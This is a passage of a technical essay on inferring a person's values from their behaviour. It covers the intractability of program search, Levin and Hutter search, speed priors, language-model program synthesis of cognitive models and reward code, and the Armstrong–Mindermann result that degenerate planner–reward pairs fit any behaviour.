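### Does worst-case hardness apply to people?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) draw a much stronger conclusion from this kind of result. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they claim to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is inherently intractable. In their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, a learner is given samples of situations and what people did in them. It must find an algorithm with a description of at most K bits that picks an appropriate behaviour more often than chance. The standard is very low. The advantage over chance may shrink as the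 situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of their length, and the learner may fail on most attempts.

The proof uses Hirahara's theorem. Suppose a fast learner could find a short program that beats chance whenever one exists. Someone could give it samples from one of Hirahara's hard cases, in which either a short program predicts perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Testing the learner's program on new samples would then show whether a perfect short program exists, so the fast learner would solve an NP-hard problem. If the argument applied to human behaviour, it would also apply to program search, which looks for a short program that reproduces someone's choices.

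Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the argument. The proof requires a learner that works on samples from any source a computer can imitate in polynomial time, but the claim is about samples of human behaviour. A learner might succeed on people and fail on Hirahara's cases. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no system can learn to classify the ImageNet photograph collection, although neural networks do this well. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is easy.

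He compares this to SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which one has to find values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm solves it if every condition mentions at most two variables, so the hardness of SAT in general doesn't show that a particular puzzle is hard. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, recorded chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

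Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as Hirahara's cases. People can follow complicated procedures, and someone who chose their lunch with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a hard-to-reverse way, would leave a record that is very hard to learn from. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and that learning may become easier if the record includes their written working. It is also unclear how much of human behaviour depends on such procedures. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that it is easy.

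His objection seems right, and it limits what Hirahara's theorem implies for program search. Unless NP problems turn out to be much easier than most computer scientists believe, the theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works on every possible record, but there could still be one that works on the records people actually produce. The theorem also describes how running time grows with problem size, so we can't use it to tell whether a 60-bit search is feasible. We can work that out from the formula for how much computation the search takes, but only for a search that tries every program.

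Guerzhoy's defence of learning is less helpful for a universal search, which has to work for every computable utility function. The image-recognition systems he mentions succeed because their designers built in assumptions that suit photographs. A universal search can't rely on such assumptions, so the worst case matters. If the search only has to work for people, its designer can use facts about people, provided the designer knows which facts are relevant.

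Despite these results, checking a given candidate can be fast. Rich and colleagues prove that checking an explanation takes only polynomial time in their setting. In the worked example, checking a candidate takes at most $10^{15}$ steps, which a computer performing $10^{13}$ steps a second would finish in under two minutes. A designer would therefore gain much more from a good way of guessing candidates than from more computation for listing them.

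## Cheaper searches and what each gives up

Brute force gives every program the same time limit t, which someone has to choose in advance. If t is too low, the search cuts off the right candidate, and if it is too high, most of the computation goes to programs that will never finish. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, avoids the choice by giving each k-bit program a $2^{-k}$ share of the computer's time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. On a prefix machine, the shares add up to at most 1.

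*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program shorter than i bits for $2^{i-k}$ steps, where k is the program's length, and checks the results. Suppose the right candidate has 10 bits and takes 1,000 steps to test against the whole record. It gets 512 steps in phase 19, which is too few, and passes in phase 20, when it gets 1,024. Phase i takes at most $2^i$ steps in total, so the first 20 phases take at most 2.1 million. A search with a fixed limit of 500 steps per program would have missed this candidate, and one with a limit of a million could have taken about two billion steps to run the programs of up to 10 bits.

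If the programs run in parallel instead of in phases, the total time to find a solution is at most

$$2^{\ell(p)} \cdot \text{time}^+(p),$$

where p is any program that solves the problem and time⁺ is its running time plus the time needed to verify its answer. So t disappears from the design, but the exponential stays. For a 38-bit candidate whose test takes $10^{15}$ steps, the bound is $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ steps, about half the computation that went into training Grok 4. Levin search saves a lot only if the right candidate is much faster than the limit a designer would have set. A test that takes $10^{12}$ steps instead of $10^{15}$ is worth about ten extra bits of program length.

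Levin search also isn't guaranteed to end. A bounded search eventually finishes its list and can report that nothing fits, but Levin search runs forever if no candidate passes. Otherwise it stops at the first candidate that passes, which in the snack example, with ties counted as fits, could easily be the constant function. Hutter notes that one can adapt Levin search to optimisation problems with a time limit, so it could return the best-scoring candidate found so far, though a longer search might have found a better one.

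An even simpler schedule gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on. Program number $k$ then takes about $2^k$ times its own running time, and a long program can be very far down the list. Even so, Hutter points out that this schedule is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor, because Levin search is itself a program on the list. That constant is very large, and large constants are also the main problem with Hutter's own algorithm.

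### A factor of five and a vast constant

Levin search only suits problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Hutter's algorithm covers any problem with an exact specification, and it replaces the factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ with 5. It starts from a program that solves the problem correctly but slowly. For values, this could be the bounded search itself, with the task of returning the candidate that has the highest posterior. Three processes then run side by side:

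- The first gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and looks for ones showing that some program p always gives the same answer as the slow program and never takes longer than a bound $t_p$.
- The second also gets 10 per cent. It calculates these bounds for the input x, here the person's record, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound.
- The third gets 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time, until a run finishes.

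The total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

for every program p that has such a proof. The doubling and restarting cost at most four times $t_p(x)$, and dividing by the third process's 80 per cent share gives the factor of 5. The middle term covers the calculation of the time bound, and $c_p$ covers the search for the proof.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a known faster one takes on the order of $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knows whether a method of order $n^2 \log n$ exists. If one does, and has the required proof, Hutter's algorithm already matches it to within the factor of 5 on large enough matrices.

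The difficulty is how large "large enough" must be, because $c_p$ is $40 \cdot 2^{\ell+1} \cdot O(\ell^2)$ for a proof of $\ell$ bits. Finding a 1,000-bit proof, which is as long as 125 characters of text, could take more than $10^{300}$ steps, compared with Lloyd's figure of $10^{120}$ operations for the universe so far. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous". Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims a bound of $O(\ell^2) \cdot t_p(x)$, with no exponential term. Since about $2^{\ell}$ strings might be the proof, it is hard to see how a search for an unknown proof could avoid the exponential, and the claim needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

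Given Hirahara's theorem, there is also probably no program that is fast on every record for the algorithm to find. If the best program takes exponential time, a running time five times as long is still exponential.

After all this computation, the designer gets exactly the answer that the full enumeration would have given. The algorithm can't use any fast method that works but has no proof. It also can't improve on the specification, and Hutter warns that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. The designer therefore has to give it an exact task, such as "return the candidate with the highest posterior", rather than a vague one, such as "find out what this person values".

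### Penalising slow programs

In Levin search, adding one bit to a program's length counts as much as doubling its running time. Schmidhuber's speed prior uses the same tradeoff to assign probabilities. In a common form, a program of k bits that runs for s steps gets the weight $2^{-k}/s$, so a 40-bit candidate that takes about a million steps has the same weight as a 50-bit candidate that takes about a thousand.

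*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) examines how well such priors predict, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities and has an expected loss of $L$. If the true distribution belongs to a known countable class, a learner that averages over the class has an expected loss of at most $L + O(\sqrt{L})$. For example, if the informed predictor makes 100 mistakes on average, the learner makes at most 100 plus some multiple of 10. For a variant of Schmidhuber's prior, the paper proves a bound only a logarithmic factor worse than for Solomonoff's prior, provided that the true probabilities can be computed in polynomial time. The same bound holds for Schmidhuber's own prior if a polynomial-time program generates the data without randomness. The first condition is more realistic for a record of human choices, because people make slips.

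These bounds don't cover data from slower processes, and they concern predictions, so a learner could meet them while attributing the wrong utility function to the person. The saving in computation is also smaller than the name suggests. The paper shows that Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time to compute, while the variant takes doubly exponential time and can't be computed in polynomial time. Both improve on the universal prior, which can't be computed at all, but neither makes the search practical.

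How well a speed prior suits a search for values depends on how quickly values can be computed. People can judge a breakfast in about a second, so a second of brain activity must be enough. If imitating that second takes $10^{15}$ steps, the penalty is about 50 bits, which is small compared with the 240 bits that ten basic values might need. Longer deliberation adds little, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the time. Someone who spends four months deciding whether to donate a kidney has thought for about ten million seconds, which adds only 23 bits.

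A bigger worry is that penalizing running time favors shortcuts. A shopper may want to do as little harm to the environment as possible but, with no time to research every product, buy whatever comes in green packaging. A candidate that values green packaging takes very few steps to run, while one that values low environmental harm may have to trace a supply chain. If the two programs are equally long but the second takes a million times as many steps, the packaging candidate starts about 20 bits ahead. Making up the difference takes about 20 choices that the harm candidate predicts correctly and the packaging candidate predicts no better than chance, but a shopper who always goes by the packaging never makes such a choice.

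A designer can reduce this bias by describing outcomes to the candidates in enough detail that the harm is already stated. Evaluating the outcome is then quick, and working out which product leads to it becomes the planner's job. With that division of labour, human values are probably fast enough for a speed prior to do them little damage. (It offers no obvious protection against a planner that picks the worst option, since finding the worst option takes no longer than finding the best.)

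### Restricted languages

Another way to save computation is to search a language that can express only some programs. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) does this for AIXI by replacing the list of all environment programs with context trees. It also plans by sampling possible futures at random instead of going through all of them.

A context tree predicts the next symbol from the most recent ones. The first branching depends on the last symbol, the second on the symbol before it, and so on down to a maximum depth D. Each leaf stores counts of what has followed that particular run of symbols. With two possible symbols, there are 458,330 such trees of depth up to 5 and about 210 billion of depth up to 6. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, average over all of them without listing any. At each node n above the maximum depth, they calculate

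$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pr\nolimits_{kt}(h_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}.$$

Here $h_n$ is the part of the history that belongs to the node. The first term is the probability of $h_n$ if older symbols don't matter. The second splits $h_n$ according to the next older symbol, 0 or 1, and multiplies the results for the two branches.

The value at the top of the tree is the sum over all trees M, each weighted by $2^{-\Gamma(M)}$, where Γ(M) is the number of nodes in M minus the number of leaves at depth D. For D = 2 there are five trees: the one that ignores the past has weight 1/2, and the other four have weight 1/8 each. The method is therefore exhaustive and favours simple trees, much like the universal prior. Yet after t cycles it stores at most on the order of $t D \log(|O||R|)$ nodes, where |O| and |R| are the numbers of possible observations and rewards.

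The drawback is that predictions can depend only on the last D symbols. A tree can represent "coffee follows a bad night" if the night falls within those symbols, but it can represent "a present every year on the same date" only if D covers a year of observations.

The shortcut doesn't work for utility functions. It lets us multiply the probabilities of two branches because each leaf's predictions depend only on that leaf's own counts. If the leaves held utilities instead, whether someone picks coffee over tea would depend on the numbers stored for both, which may be on different branches, so the calculation couldn't be split by branch. A context tree could still predict the person's choices directly, but it would be a device in the sense of Orseau and colleagues, with no utility function in it.

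Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning over a fixed set of features restricts the utility function instead. The designer lists the features of an outcome that might matter, and a candidate is one weight per feature, as in the snack example, except that the weights can now be any real numbers. Usually, the planner picks option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$, so slips are rare when the difference in utility is large. A higher $\beta$ means fewer slips.

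Since there are infinitely many possible weights, the method draws samples from the posterior. It starts with arbitrary weights, makes a small random change and tests the new weights against the record. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability than the old ones, it keeps them. If they have half the probability, it keeps them half of the time. Over many rounds, the share it spends at each set of weights approaches that set's posterior probability. A run of 100,000 rounds takes about as many tests as a search through all programs of up to 16 bits, but it can adjust the weights of dozens of features at once.

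With enough rounds, the sampling converges on the correct posterior for the listed features. A finite run can get stuck near one good explanation and never reach another, though running it from several starting points can sometimes reveal this. A missing feature is harder to notice. In the snack example, the person may have turned down cereal bar B because they are allergic to the nuts in it. The listed features are sweet, healthy and cheap, so the method can only attribute the choice to a slip or a dislike of healthy food. If the healthier option keeps containing nuts, more data will make the dislike look more certain.

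### Candidates from a language model

A language model can write candidate utility functions in an ordinary programming language, so the search isn't limited to a fixed list of features, and training on code and text helps the model make sensible guesses. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024) introduced FunSearch, the best-known method of this kind. It was developed for problems whose solutions, like candidate utility functions, are hard to find but easy to evaluate. The model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the better ones go back into the prompt to guide further proposals. The evaluator is essential because language models tend to make things up.

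In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues adapted FunSearch to data from three species that performed a classic reward-learning task. For each species, the programs it found outperformed the best existing cognitive models.

Many of the same researchers wrote a follow-up, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), which used five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. In the human task, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points, with the payoffs changing over time. The search first looked only for programs that fit the data well, then simplified them without letting the fit drop below a set minimum.

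The best-fitting programs beat expert-written models on all five datasets when tested on subjects the search had not used. Their normalised likelihood, roughly the average probability that a program gives to each actual choice, was higher by 5.8 percentage points for people and by about 0.5 to 1.4 points for the animals. These programs did about as well overall as neural networks, but they were almost 13 times as complex as the expert models by a standard measure of the effort needed to understand code. Simplifying them to the lowest floor removed about 90 per cent of that effort. Of the 58 programs the researchers tested, 54 still fitted significantly better than the expert models.

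In the programs, the latest reward from a key replaces the old estimate of that key's value, while every reward slightly raises the estimates for the other keys. This implies that a high reward on the last press makes people repeat it, but that high rewards from earlier presses make them switch. The researchers found this odd enough to check separately, and the data show the pattern.

These programs describe how subjects learn from rewards that the experimenters set. They don't infer what the subjects wanted, so they offer a search for values only a better planner. They also complicate the search's assumptions, because some contain a tendency to repeat a choice regardless of reward, and in the monkey data they treat a liking for novelty as separate from expected reward. A designer would have to decide whether the monkeys value novelty or whether the liking for it is just part of how they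 choose.

A search of this kind can also find programs that look up the choice they are supposed to predict, or use outcomes that the person hadn't yet seen. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) describe such programs in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*. Their system tests for them by scrambling the later data and checking whether the earlier predictions change. It generated only 200 candidates per run, with a 32-billion-parameter model on two graphics cards, and its final models usually fitted better than the standard ones on planning, learning and memory tasks.

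The search's result depended on which program it started from, whereas an exhaustive search would return the same answer from any starting point. Kwon and colleagues measured fit by the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better. On the planning task, runs averaged 240.5 when they started from a null model and 221.2 when they started from a simple learning model, compared with 255.2 for the best standard model. On the learning task, starting from the null model gave the better fit, 70.6 compared with 74.5.

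*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with brute force. The researchers studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle, and the model proposed changes to a few lines that might reproduce the mistake. They ran every altered program and kept those that gave exactly the person's answer.

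The language model's proposals, 15 per wrong answer, explained 52.5 per cent of the non-trivial wrong attempts on the 400 training puzzles. An exhaustive search through all single-line changes tried more than 16 million edits and explained 25.8 per cent. The model made far fewer attempts but found 89 per cent of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found. The 11 per cent it missed is a rare measurement of what is lost by not searching exhaustively. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it could change several lines at once and saw the wrong answer before proposing anything.

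As in the learning tasks, the goal was known in advance, since everyone was trying to solve the puzzle. The study resembles nigerweiss's 2012 proposal to give people simple, known goals and learn from their mistakes. Programs that reproduced errors on the training puzzles were on average 19.1 per cent shorter than the correct ones, while the same procedure shortened programs by only 5.2 per cent when the target was the correct answer. A planner that sometimes uses too simple a rule would therefore be more realistic than one that makes random errors. But about half of the errors had no matching program, and the procedure starts by editing a correct program, which nobody has for a person's values.

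Jha and colleagues use a 16-billion-parameter model to generate 30 programs per prediction from observed moves alone. In their main human study, ten people acted out ten instructions, such as patrolling a grid or moving blocks, for 30 moves each. The programs predicted several moves ahead with an accuracy of up to 33 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for asking a language model directly. They also transferred to new grids without further observation. But they only predict actions and do not infer what the person wants.

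### Reward functions written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) recovers a reward function written as code. A language model receives examples of an expert doing a task and of random behaviour, then writes Python functions that take a state of the environment and return a number. A function scores well if it gives high numbers to the expert's states and low numbers to the others. The model then uses the states that a function got wrong to rewrite the code, and the best functions go on to the next round. In some experiments, the researchers also trained an agent on the best function and added the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes functions that an agent can score well on without doing the task.

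Most of the evidence comes from BabyAI, a set of small grid mazes with tasks such as "go to the red ball" or "open two doors". With eight expert examples per task, the search found functions that separated expert from random states perfectly on unseen examples from all 20 levels. The harder test is whether an agent trained on the recovered function can do the task. The figures are success rates, and the first column shows agents trained on the true reward:

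| Task | True reward | Recovered reward | Earlier method, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object at a location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Many tasks with one function | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

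The search took fewer than 100 rounds in the setting with many tasks. On simulated walking robots, it needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. It matched or nearly matched the true reward on some robots. It did worse than earlier methods on the most complex robot, a humanoid, perhaps because the model processes long lists of numbers poorly. Sapora and colleagues also recovered rewards for three clock tasks on an Android phone, such as setting a timer, using 8 to 12 human demonstrations per task.

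These are real reward functions, but the conditions were much easier than they would be in a search for a person's values. In the mazes, the expert was an algorithm that solved every task optimally, so the search didn't have to account for mistakes. The researchers also counted only the last state of each expert run as a success, because the maze ends when the task is done. A record of someone's life doesn't mark the moments when they got what they wanted. On the phone, the negative examples came from other apps, so a function that only recognised the clock app could have passed much of the test.

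The perfect scores for separating states are also weak evidence. In the matching-door task, the recovered function separated expert states from random ones without error, yet agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. The function may have described the goal correctly but given too little guidance along the way, or it may have rewarded the wrong thing. Sapora and colleagues observed the first problem in other cases and fixed it by asking for a more gradual reward.

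| Work | Task | What the programs provide |
|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | One reward-learning task, three species | Predictions of choices |
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Five reward-learning datasets, people and animals | Predictions of choices |
| Kwon and colleagues | Planning, learning and memory experiments | Predictions of responses |
| LeGris and colleagues | 6,261 distinct human errors on abstract puzzles | Rules that reproduce each error |
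| Jha and colleagues | Grid worlds and a simulated household | Predictions of actions |
| Sapora and colleagues | Mazes, simulated robots and clock tasks on a phone | Reward functions |

### Training data as the prior

A language model assigns a probability to every program it could write by multiplying the probabilities of the program's successive tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. Jha and colleagues use this product as the prior in place of $2^{-\ell}$. It still tends to favour short programs, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, but it also favours familiar ones. Suppose a Python program has 800 characters, or 6,400 bits as plain text, and consists of 200 tokens with an average probability of about 1/2 each. The language model gives it a probability of about $2^{-200}$, which is what the $2^{-\ell}$ prior would give a 200-bit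 program.

Even a probability of $2^{-200}$ is too small to find one exact text in practice. The method works because a huge number of different texts would serve equally well. If the model writes a suitable program one time in ten, 30 attempts have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one, but at one time in a thousand the chance falls to 3 per cent. Brute force would eventually find the program in both cases.

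In a search for values, a model is likely to propose motives that people often write about. It can easily suggest why someone always orders the second-cheapest wine, because many texts explain that diners don't want to look stingy. It is much less likely to suggest the right motive for someone who chooses wine bottles by their shape so that they can hold candles on a relative's grave later. A model trained to be agreeable might also be less likely to suggest spite or contempt, although none of these studies tested that. The search can only use the data to choose among the candidates the model proposes, so if the right one is missing, a larger record will increase confidence in a wrong one.

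The maze results are weak evidence for this. Sapora and colleagues designed three levels that don't appear in any public code, so the language model could not have seen them in training. One of these, the matching-door task, has by far the largest gap between the true and the recovered reward among the results above. The other new level in the table shows no gap, but agents almost always failed it even with the true reward. The matching-door result is only one task, and poor guidance may explain its gap as well as unfamiliarity does. Testing more goals that no one has written about would be an easy way to find out.

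In Jha and colleagues' method, the language model is given the person's moves before it writes the programs, so the prior it assigns to each program already reflects how well that program fits the moves. The method then multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the same moves, which counts the evidence twice and makes the result look more certain than it should. This matters little for predicting the next step in a grid, but it would matter more for a machine like the sandwich drone, which should ask whenever it is unsure what the person wants.

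A designer can restore the formal guarantee by spending half of the computer's time testing proposals from the language model and half on Levin search. This takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two would alone, and the search eventually reaches every program. With a budget the size of Grok 4's training run, however, the Levin half would only reach programs of up to about 37 bits if each test took $10^{15}$ steps. Any longer candidate would have to come from the language model.

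## When a program fits but does not capture the person's values

In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. With roughly these resources, the designer could raise both bounds at will and test every candidate program against everything the person would ever do. Christiano's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of goal inference, and he thinks it is wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

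Identifying the person's values is hard even though the table specifies everything they will do. A machine that reproduced the table perfectly would also reproduce every mistake in it. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which choices were mistakes, and that depends on the planner. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what the search is meant to find. Simple error models can work in narrow tasks such as driving between two places, but he expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company.

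### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Two utility functions fit anything a person does. The constant function rates every action as equally good, which is how it passed the exact-match test in the snack example. The "do what was observed" function assigns 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. Under this second function, even mistakes count as what the person wants, so a man who accidentally locks himself out every week would be counted as wanting to.

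Even with a preference for short programs, a long record of behaviour favours a program that just reproduces what was observed. In universal IRL, a candidate that mispredicts a fifth of 10,000 two-way choices scores about 7,200 bits worse than one that mispredicts none. A 7,000-bit program that reproduces all the person's habits, including their errors, would therefore beat a 240-bit candidate that describes their real goals and treats the errors as random slips. A low length bound would exclude the longer program, so in this respect unlimited computation makes the problem worse by allowing longer programs into the search.

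The forum post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes an extra charge that deals with the constant function. It adds to the length of a utility function U the number of bits it takes to single out the person's behaviour b from all the behaviours that would maximise U:

$$\ell(U) - \log_2 P(b \mid U)$$

Here P(b | U) is b's share of the universal prior's weight among the programs that maximise U.

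Suppose a commuter's behaviour takes 60 bits to describe. The constant function takes 3 bits but rules out no behaviour, so its total is about 63. "Do what was observed" takes the 60-bit description plus perhaps 10 bits to turn it into a utility function, and it leaves nothing else to specify, so its total is 70. A function that rewards getting to work by nine with as little walking as possible might take 20 bits, plus perhaps 15 to pick out the commuter's actual route, for a total of 35. The post calls the saving over "do what was observed" the agent's telos, which is 35 bits here. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because its only plausible goal is to give the outputs it gives.

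Universal IRL already penalises a candidate by one bit for every two-way tie, as in the comparison with the all-zero candidate. The telos penalty is smaller when the behaviour is regular. If someone takes the left-hand door a thousand times when both doors lead to the same room, the constant function receives a penalty of a thousand bits in universal IRL but only a few bits under telos.

A commenter on the post objected that some behaviour has no utility function, such as that of an agent that always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If each move reveals a preference, then B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, which no assignment of numbers to states can satisfy. The reply was that a utility function over histories can reward following this rule. The commenter answered that a function fitted only to past moves can't predict the next one.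 That is true of a table of past moves, but "A to B, B to C, C to A" is a short rule that predicts every future move, though it doesn't credibly explain why the agent moves in a cycle.

The penalty has two weaknesses when used to search for human values. First, it assumes that the agent maximises its utility function perfectly, so it can't distinguish a bias from a goal. Second, *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* places people somewhere between the calculator and a machine built to maximise paperclips, on the grounds that even their simplest utility function isn't much simpler than a list of evolved habits. If so, a search for goals would have only a small advantage over a search for habits.

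The saving is probably smaller than the post suggests, even for the paperclip machine. The machine is a program made up of a planner and a short goal, so describing its behaviour can't take more bits than its code does, although the post calls that behaviour tremendously complex. Its telos is therefore not much more than the length of its planner, which the calculation doesn't count as part of the utility function.

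### Degenerate pairs

If the search must also find the planner, the planner can contain the information that the constant function lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann study this problem in a setting where a person in state s takes an action a and moves to another state. A reward function R assigns each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1. A policy π specifies what the person does in every state, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows π completely and wants to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

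Armstrong and Mindermann first show that every reward function can fit the person's behavior, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the person's policy π. The record of behavior therefore can't rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner. They see this as a case of Hume's argument that no description of what is implies what ought to be.

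A machine that picks a plan anyway can't limit the damage very well. Let $V_R$ be the total reward that a plan earns under R. The plan's loss under R is the best achievable total minus $V_R$, and its loss under −R is $V_R$ minus the worst achievable total. Adding them gives

$$\text{loss}_R + \text{loss}_{-R} = \max V_R - \min V_R.$$

If the best plan scores 100 under R and the worst scores 0, a plan that scores 70 loses 30 under R and 70 under −R. For any plan, at least one of the two losses is half the gap between the best and worst scores or more. Since both reward functions are compatible with the record, the machine can't rule out a loss half as large as the worst possible one.

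Giving simpler explanations more weight does not remove this result, though it usually removes results of this kind. Suppose a smoker buys nicotine patches every Monday and cigarettes every Friday. The reasonable explanation is that he wants to quit and gives in at the end of the week, but three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function fit his behaviour just as well. They use the constant reward 0, the function $R_\pi$ that rewards doing what his policy π does, and the greedy planner $p_g$, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

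| Pair | Explanation of the smoker | What a machine acting on it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pair | He wants to quit but gives in on Fridays | Help him get through Friday |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | He wants nothing, and his habits produce the purchases | Anything |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | He wants exactly these purchases and never errs | Buy him patches and cigarettes |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | He hates exactly these purchases and always picks what he hates | Buy anything else |

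The proof that these pairs are simple takes three steps. Start with the shortest pair that fits, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, and the instruction to do so adds only a few bits. From π, another short instruction produces any of the degenerate pairs. For $(p_\pi, 0)$ it says "output π whatever the reward is, and set the reward to 0". For $(p_g, R_\pi)$ it says "give 1 to the action that π would take, and pick the action with the highest reward". Writing K for the length of the shortest program that produces something, this gives

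$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair (p, R) that fits. The constant c is the cost of the conversions in the chosen programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small.

The same argument applies to the mirror images from the snack example. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program at most a few bits longer. We therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite by preferring short programs.

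### Is the right pair much longer than the shortest?

The inequality alone does not show that a search would return a degenerate pair, because c bits can make a big difference to a pair's weight under the universal prior. If c were 40 and the right pair were the shortest one, a degenerate pair could have as little as a trillionth of its weight. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a second claim, that any reasonable pair is well above the minimum length. They conjecture this and argue for it informally.

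They mainly argue that a reasonable pair contains information that the behaviour alone does not. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an error known as anchoring. A reasonable pair has to include how strong this effect is in every situation and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this information because they do not divide behaviour into wants and errors.

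People also draw the line between wants and errors in different places. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect what people say about their own values. A particular division therefore partly reflects who made it, and recording that takes extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, which they call indicative but not a proof.

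The conjecture could still be false. If the brain contains one part that evaluates outcomes and another that pursues them, the shortest description of behaviour might consist of those two parts, and the reasonable pair would then be close to the shortest. But the brain might be a collection of habits and reflexes with no clean division, in which case someone has to impose one from outside. Christiano leans towards the second view when he calls human decisions the product of "a complicated mess" of interacting processes. Even on the first view, the reasonable pair and its mirror image would differ in length by only a few bits, so some doubt about the sign would remain.

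### Why a time bound does not help

The degenerate pair of the greedy planner and $R_\pi$ seems slow at first, because the planner has to check each available action to find the one that $R_\pi$ rewards, and each check runs π again. With a thousand actions, this takes about a thousand times as long as running π once. A designer might hope that the time bound t, or a prior that penalises slow programs, would exclude the pair.

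Armstrong and Mindermann test this with two measures of complexity that include running time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs, so running a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits. The other adds the running time itself, so the same slowdown would add far more, but a small change to the planner avoids the slowdown. They let the planner read the reward function's source code. If the code has the form "run π and reward whatever it does", the planner runs π once and takes the action π chooses. Otherwise it works as before. The pair then takes hardly longer to run than π itself. The pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ doesn't need this change because its planner never uses the reward.

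The same reasoning applies to a hard time bound. A degenerate pair can compute π by running the right pair. If the right pair finishes within t steps, the degenerate pair needs only slightly more, so a bound with any slack allows both.

Setting separate length limits for the reward function and the planner fails too. A limit on the reward function still allows the constant reward, and a limit on the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them. For example, a mixture could have the smoker act purely out of habit from Monday to Wednesday and perfectly maximise $R_\pi$ for the rest of the week. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that most proposals of this sort come from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards.

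### Adding assumptions about people

Their remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. People must already use some, because they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. If the theorem applies to machines, it also applies to people, so this agreement must depend on something besides behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

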